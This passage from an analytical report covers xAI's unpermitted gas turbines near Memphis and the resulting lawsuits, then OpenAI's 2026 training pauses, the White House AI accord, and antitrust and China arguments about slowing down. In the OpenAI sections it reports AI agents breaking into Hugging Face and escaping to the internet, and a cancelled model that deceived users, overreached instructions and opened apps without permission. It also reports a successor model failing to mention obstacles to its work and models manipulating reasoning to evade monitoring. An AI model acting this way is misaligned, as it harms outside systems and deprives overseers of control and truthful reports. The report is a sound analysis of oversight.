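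The companies also buy a lot of clean power. Google signed contracts for 12 gigawatts in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. Its operational emissions fell by 2% while its electricity use rose by 37%, according to Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. The drop in emissions relies on market-based accounting, but long contracts can help developers finance plants they would not otherwise build. These plants take time to build. Microsoft has contracts for up to 40 gigawatts of renewable power, of which 19 are operating, and has meanwhile turned to new gas generators for several proposed projects, according to Trellis.

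Competition rewards companies for using less electricity per task. Doing so lowers their costs and lets a company with a limited grid connection sell more AI. Amazon reports that its Trainium3 chip produces more than five times as much output per megawatt as the chip before it. A monopolist would also want to save on electricity, but would risk less by being slow to do it.

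## Gas turbines at the Memphis data centres

Elon Musk's company xAI has twice chosen to generate power from gas on site rather than wait for the grid, first at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and then at a power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Both times it ran turbines before it had air permits for them. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and made it part of a division called SpaceXAI.

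### A year without permits in Memphis

Construction of the first data centre, Colossus 1, began in spring 2024 beside historically Black neighbourhoods, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. It was operating by that June, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The law centre, which represents xAI's opponents in court, counted 35 gas turbines at the site. Together they could produce 421 megawatts, as De Chant (2025) reports in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*.

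xAI applied for permits only the following winter, six months after the turbines had started, and none of them had controls to limit smog-causing emissions, according to Wittenberg's *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (2025). The county health department's position was that temporary turbines didn't need permits, as The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* relates. Officials cited an exemption of up to 364 days, according to Fortune (2025). Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the law centre, replied in June 2025 that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that the 364 days had run out anyway. Floodlight reports that longstanding policy at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also required permits.

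On 2 July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 turbines. These had to use selective catalytic reduction, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. The health department said xAI had met all the environmental rules, according to the Tri-State Defender. Belanger (2025) notes in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* that images still showed 24 turbines on the site. Two weeks later the civil rights organisation NAACP (2025) and a local group appealed against the permit.

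The permit mattered because it required pollution controls. If xAI had waited for it before running the turbines, the neighbours would not have been exposed to a year of untreated exhaust.

### Sixty-nine turbines in Southaven

In the same month that the county granted its permit, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines in Southaven would not need one. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), the regulator called the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The turbines power Colossus 2, a second data centre on the Memphis side of the state line.

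The number of turbines then rose quickly. The counts below come from Stan; Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), which relays figures from Mississippi Today; Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026); and Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

| Date | Turbines without air permits | Capacity of the plant | Origin of the count |
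|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | – | Court filings |
| April 2026 | At least 27 | At least 495 MW | The NAACP's complaint |
| June 2026 | 57 | – | Court filings |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 | – | Regulators' emails |
| Later in July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | State regulators |

Some of the increase after April may reflect turbines that were already there, since the complaint gave only a minimum number and xAI had acknowledged fewer than half of the 69.

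At the end of July 2026, xAI agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines as a permanent 1.2-gigawatt gas plant came online (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026). The removal would take a year (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, 2026). The permanent turbines were late, so the regulator let xAI run some of the temporary ones for another five months (Lin, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026), which meant they could run for up to 17 months in total.

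The permanent turbines have air permits. After a two-day hearing in November, Mississippi's permit board upheld its approval of 41 of them, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* describes the regulator as ruling "in favor of itself".

### The lawsuit

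The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens take polluters to court. It asked the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it asked for an emergency order to stop the pollution while the case continued, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

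In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and end it, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". The Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work, Gaffney reports. The Pentagon also had a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military "relies on Grok for targeting operations".

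On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but not end it, because Congress had meant citizens to be able to sue even when governments chose not to enforce the law. Within days the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

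On 30 October Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted. The regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its contrary view, but that view did not bind the court. Rozier's *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026) reports the regulator's response that the order did not bind it and that, once the case was over, it would make sure its policies complied with the law. The court has not yet decided whether xAI owes penalties.

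xAI can reasonably say that it did what the state told it was legal. That defence isn't available for another violation that Rozier describes. In July 2026 state inspectors found that xAI had begun construction in Southaven, partly on the site of a planned $20 billion data centre, without the permits that protect streams from polluted runoff. At the data-centre site, work seemed to have started around the beginning of the year, although the last such permit had expired in 2023. xAI told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million. At the legal maximum of $25,000 a day, that is 244 daily fines, but it is only 0.03% of the cost of the planned data centre.

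### Emissions and the air people breathe

The NAACP estimated in its complaint that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By October its lawyers put the figure for the plant at more than 5,000 tons, along with more than 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The increase in nitrogen oxides is roughly in line with the growth in turbines, since a plant of 1,775 megawatts could emit about 6,100 tons at the complaint's rate of 3.4 tons per megawatt.

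These figures come from one side of a lawsuit and describe what the turbines could emit. A turbine that runs for half the year emits roughly half as much. The figures also don't measure how much pollution reaches a particular street, which depends on the wind and on how high the hot exhaust rises before it spreads.

Different ways of measuring the air can therefore produce different results and all be correct. A few days of ground sampling can show ordinary pollution levels because the wind was blowing the exhaust away from the monitors. A satellite can cover months, but it measures the whole column of air, including exhaust high above the ground. Ozone, the main ingredient of smog, is even harder to trace because it forms from nitrogen oxides over several hours, often miles downwind, so a monitor beside the plant could miss most of it.

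A convincing study would compare the air upwind and downwind of the turbines at the same hours, before and after they started. It would also have to allow for traffic and other industry, which emit many of the same pollutants. The operator of a large new source of pollution normally has to model how its emissions will spread before getting a permit, so starting the turbines without a permit meant starting them without that modelling.

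### The people next door

About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the Southaven site are Black, according to Stanciuc. The figure excludes people on the Mississippi side, where the plant stands. Gaffney describes Colonial Hills, a neighbourhood on that side, as mixed-income. Taylor Logsdon bought a house there for $79,000 about 11 years before the turbines arrived. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think they could afford to move.

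Logsdon's children say the noise keeps them awake at night. Gaffney compares it to a plane that takes off and never leaves, and found that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports that residents filed a proposed class action in June 2026, saying the plant had lowered their home values and quality of life. Neighbours can hear where the noise comes from, so it is easier to connect to the turbines than an asthma attack would be.

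In September xAI offered to buy the homes of residents who agreed not to sue, as Ireland (2026) reports in *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue*. Buying homes at a fair price would make the company pay for some of the harm it causes. But it would help only people willing to leave, and nitrogen oxides travel further than noise, so people who live too far away to hear the turbines could still be exposed.

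### What Memphis gets in return

xAI says it has invested billions of dollars in Memphis, pays millions in local taxes and has created hundreds of jobs. It was also spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a plant to recycle water, according to Fortune. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, called the 15 permitted turbines an emergency backup and credited the city's "renowned business-friendly regulatory environment" for the approval.

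The company has also reduced its dependence on turbines. A satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 Tesla Megapacks (large batteries) at its Memphis site, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Batteries can cover short peaks in demand that would otherwise need extra turbines, though they generate no power. The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reports that Colossus 2 was connected to the regional grid by early December, and that the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the grid, said the connection shouldn't affect Memphis customers' rates.

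Most of these benefits come from the data centres, regardless of how xAI powers them. They count in favour of the turbines only if waiting for grid power would have delayed the benefits or sent them to another city. The NAACP dates the first turbines in Southaven to August 2025, about 16 months before the grid connection. If the grid can now supply all of Colossus 2, the turbines brought the region jobs and taxes about 16 months earlier, in exchange for the noise and exhaust. The gain is more than 16 months if the grid can't yet supply the whole site.

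### Haste with and without rivals

xAI brought in portable turbines because the grid couldn't deliver enough power on its timeline, Gaffney reports. Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gaffney that companies go as fast as possible because they lose potential revenue every day they are not online. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that revenue at $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt.

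On that estimate, the possible penalties are too small to make waiting worthwhile. The 27 turbines in the complaint average about 18 megawatts, so each could support roughly $183 million to $220 million of revenue a year. The maximum penalty for a year-long violation is about $45 million. Even if the court imposed that for every turbine, xAI would lose at most a quarter of the revenue. These figures are for revenue, not profit, some turbines are only spares, and the court could find several violations per turbine. But it could also be lenient, because the regulator had told xAI that it needed no permit.

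A monopolist would also hurry to avoid losing revenue, but less than a company whose customers could leave for a rival. Speed is certainly part of how xAI competes, so it has more to lose by waiting for the grid than a company that doesn't sell speed. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, think SpaceX may be the fastest data-centre builder in the world, and expect it to become the biggest AI cloud, a business that rents out computing power.

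This makes competition a plausible cause, but that is an inference from the company's incentives. In court, xAI has cited the regulator's advice and the military's use of Grok, neither of which shows that it was worried about a rival. The Justice Department argued that shutting off the power would threaten American AI innovation, but that argument is about a race between countries, and government lawyers made it after the turbines were running.

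Weak enforcement probably also mattered. Any company would be tempted to start at once if a regulator told it that it needed no permit, even without rivals. Regulators may have been lenient because cities and states compete for data centres, which would be a different race from the one between AI developers.

Microsoft and Meta have also turned to gas, so the preference isn't unique to xAI, and slow grid connections combined with competition would explain it well. That explanation may not extend to running dozens of turbines without air permits. If the AI race were enough to cause that, we would expect to find it at most frontier developers' sites. xAI's own attitude to rules would be the better explanation if the practice turned out to be rare.

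Judge Brown's ruling may eventually provide a better test. If higher courts agree with her, developers could no longer count on avoiding permits by putting turbines on trailers, so each could wait for a permit without expecting a rival to get ahead by skipping one. If xAI then waited, that would suggest that fear of falling behind was a large part of why it had not waited before, although the greater risk of penalties could also explain the change.

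## Decisions to delay, pause or coordinate

The AI race still leaves developers some choice about whether to stop work. OpenAI stopped twice in 2026 while its rivals carried on, and it also cancelled a model weeks before its planned release.

### What OpenAI stopped

The first pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Engineers used the time to better isolate the training computers, attack their own defences to find weak points, and extend the monitoring of models in training.

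On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed the release to do more safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Selected organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, but only trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

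In late September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades to its defences after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

During this second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling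 tasks without human help. Deception and overreach would do the most damage on such tasks, because nobody is watching each step.

| What OpenAI delayed | Length of the delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks | To strengthen isolation and monitoring |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | To set higher standards of safety and security first |
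| The release of GPT-6 Astra | At most 27 days | Possible "critical" hacking abilities |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor at most seven weeks later than the planned launch | Deception and going beyond instructions |

OpenAI had released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported about the same results as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. So the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet was probably close to that of GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, and OpenAI did not wait for a model that was better in every respect.

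### What the delays cost

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The only figure it published is the 20% compute overhead for monitoring, so the same chips can do about a sixth less of the monitored work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't bill customers for the overhead.

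Customers would hardly have noticed the pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days into the second pause. A week later, with the pause still on, it presented many new products at its annual developer conference, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Stopping training delays the models a company will sell months later, so some of the cost may not have appeared yet.

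Rivals did not gain a lasting lead either. Four days before OpenAI announced the first pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies still released new models on the same day in September.

In October, when OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the cancelled model would have beaten it. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's latest model.

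Investors do not seem to have been deterred either. Basu reports that the day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Sam Altman did postpone the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". That could be a real sacrifice, though OpenAI had two security failures to explain and might have wanted to postpone anyway.

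In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. The release dates support this, but the delays lasted only weeks. They show that a leading developer can withstand a two-week pause. No frontier developer has tried pausing for six months, so it is unclear whether one could withstand that.

### When caution pays

A company can pause out of self-interest. In the example of Alder and Birch, hurrying was worth 3 extra units of the market and carried an expected loss of 2. Suppose Alder based that loss on a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it 20. Then its agents break into another company, and it raises its estimate of the chance to 20%. The expected loss is now 4, so Alder does better to slow down even if Birch doesn't. The race is as intense as before, but Alder has learned that its own accidents are more likely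 than it thought.

OpenAI had several reasons of this kind. Four senior people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, according to CBS News. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack came on 16 November, too late to have caused any of these decisions, but the company's lawyers could have anticipated a similar one.

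The cancelled model is weaker evidence of restraint than the training pauses. A company might withhold a model that lies about its work and opens applications without permission simply because businesses would not keep paying for it. The pauses are harder to explain as a product decision, because their main purpose was to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face rather than customers. Fear of lawsuits and regulators or sincere alarm would explain them better.

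Whatever the motive, the caution came late. Basu relates a New York Times report of 29 September that people inside OpenAI had warned its executives about safety months before the first break-ins, and that the executives had disregarded them. If that is right, the company could have slowed down just as freely in the spring, but did so only after an accident had given it more to lose by carrying on. I think the most useful lesson of the pauses is that competition does not force every developer to press on regardless, though it may still make developers wait for an accident before they stop.

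Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause more favorably, calling it a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. This leaves the problem of who decides how much time is enough. Freedman expected the answer to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

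### Calls to slow down together

On 6 September, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, and he wanted the companies' own safety frameworks to become compulsory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

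One of Pachocki's reasons was that models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers check on a model partly by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can manipulate that reasoning and can complete some complicated tasks without writing any. He expected progress to depend increasingly on whether developers could trust their monitoring. A company that can't tell what its models are doing has a reason to slow down whether or not it has rivals.

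Pachocki also said that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from rogue agents and from people who misuse AI. Kahn thinks this argument is circular, since it offers more powerful AI as the remedy for powerful AI. But an attacker who ignores a slowdown will not get weaker when everyone else stops, so the argument isn't entirely circular. The need for better defences is smaller if most developers slow down together, which makes the argument much stronger against pausing alone than against pausing jointly. Pachocki warned that the argument must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

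OpenAI published a second post the same day with a different emphasis. In it, the company reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and said that its research organisation already used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. It admitted that it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

Dario Amodei has argued for slowing down more often than any other company leader, and Anthropic has started to act on this with its 14-day wait, although in February it had dropped its pledge to pause. More than 1,300 computer scientists have also signed an open letter. Axios reports that all the frontier companies have signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and it describes "pacing" as a blander word than "pausing". Signing a letter requires almost nothing of a company, so these signatures are better evidence of what developers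 think they ought to say than of what they will do.

OpenAI has since been more specific about what it would accept. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to work on standards with other developers "with or without government support", and to advocate international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives, but leaves detailed proposals on pacing for later.

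### The White House accord

The most prominent joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

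1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

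Banks have similar controls, internal checks and outside audits, but a supervisor can also fine or close them. The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

How much the four layers add depends on how independent they are. The fourth, the board committee, mostly reads what the other three report. If each of those three would miss a given fault 20% of the time, and they look at different evidence, all three will miss it in only 0.8% of cases. But if the internal team and the auditor both rely on the same faulty monitoring records, they may all miss it nearly 20% of the time. The accord would therefore do much more good if auditors could run their own tests and inspect the company's systems directly, as METR's staff did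 at Anthropic and OpenAI.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop or release AI models, so Gan's model predicts that they would not slow the race. None sets a minimum time for testing either, so a company could satisfy all four and still give its auditor only three days. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the job as done.

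The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and good practice. These meetings could be the most useful part of the agreement, since doubts about what a rival is doing can be enough to make two companies hurry. They are also the part that could get the companies into legal trouble.

### Could slowing down be illegal?

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

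American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. It allows a company to decide on its own to slow down, even if it says publicly that others should do the same. In the summer, OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic said it had no need to. This weakens the subscribers' case, because companies carrying out a secret agreement would presumably have paused together.

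An explicit agreement to slow down would be legally riskier, and a good motive might not make it lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. The case for slowing AI development is close to the engineers' argument. AI developers could answer that they would be agreeing on safety standards, which courts treat more leniently than agreements about price, but a promise to delay every new model would be harder to describe as a safety standard.

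Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, because two companies can probably warn each other about a security hole without much legal danger, but agreeing on a release date would be riskier. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test methods and incident reports, but it would not help much with a joint pause.

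All four companies signed the accord 11 days after the lawsuit. The lawsuit may have made them more careful about what they signed, but the administration wanted them to press ahead and was very unlikely to ask them to slow development. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the legal problem, because companies obeying the same law have not made an agreement with one another.

### Protecting the leaders

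Critics of joint standards say that big companies use them to keep small ones out. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would serve its own interests. Compliance does cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $50 million programme of controls and audits would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. New York's law addresses this by exempting smaller developers from its main duties. The accord was written for the six companies that signed it. If others later have to follow standards that those six worked out in private, the critics will have a good point.

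A slowdown could help or hurt newcomers, depending on its form. Suppose the leader's models are at level 10, a newcomer's are at 6, and each gains one level a month. A rule that bars anyone from going above 10 for four months lets the newcomer catch up. A rule that halves everyone's speed leaves it four levels behind and doubles the time it takes to reach 10. Someone who suspects the leaders of self-interest should therefore worry less about a cap on the most advanced models than about a limit on everyone's research. OpenAI's pauses worked like a cap, since they gave its rivals a chance to catch up.

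### Slower than China

The other main objection, which Trump seems to find persuasive, is that China would overtake American companies if they slowed down. Days after the accord, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The objection is stronger the longer the delay and the smaller the American lead. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day wait delayed American companies by four months. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, a four-month delay would cut an eight-month American lead to four months, but it would put China ahead if the lead were only three months. OpenAI's two training pauses totalled less than four weeks, so they provide little evidence about delays long enough to change which country leads.

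Chinese developers might slow down too, however. They can learn from American models and published research, and would have less to learn from if American companies released less. They might also slow down for their own safety if their models start to break out of tests, as OpenAI's did. But an American company that slows down can't count on any of this, and an agreement with China would need some way to check what each side was training. Pachocki wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. I find the objection strong against a long pause by American companies alone, but weak against outside audits, which need not delay anyone much. It is also an argument for an agreement that includes China.

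### Publication, pay and pollution

Nearly all these measures concern testing and security. The outside audits proposed in the accord could make evaluations more rigorous, but none of its four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. In its August statement, OpenAI was unusually open about the gaps in its earlier monitoring. But Kahn reports that evidence emerged a few weeks later that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed.

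The measures also do not help data workers. An agreement among developers on raters' pay would raise antitrust problems of its own, though each developer could still set a minimum for its contractors. At OpenAI, the new monitoring may make some jobs harder. When it raises its most serious kind of alert, the teams on call are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The accord does not protect employees who speak out, and ten days after signing it, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers.

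The accord's controls don't mention electricity, water or exhaust, and xAI signed it during a lawsuit over its gas turbines. Safety and environmental goals conflict slightly here, because a monitoring system that needs 20% more computing power also needs more electricity.
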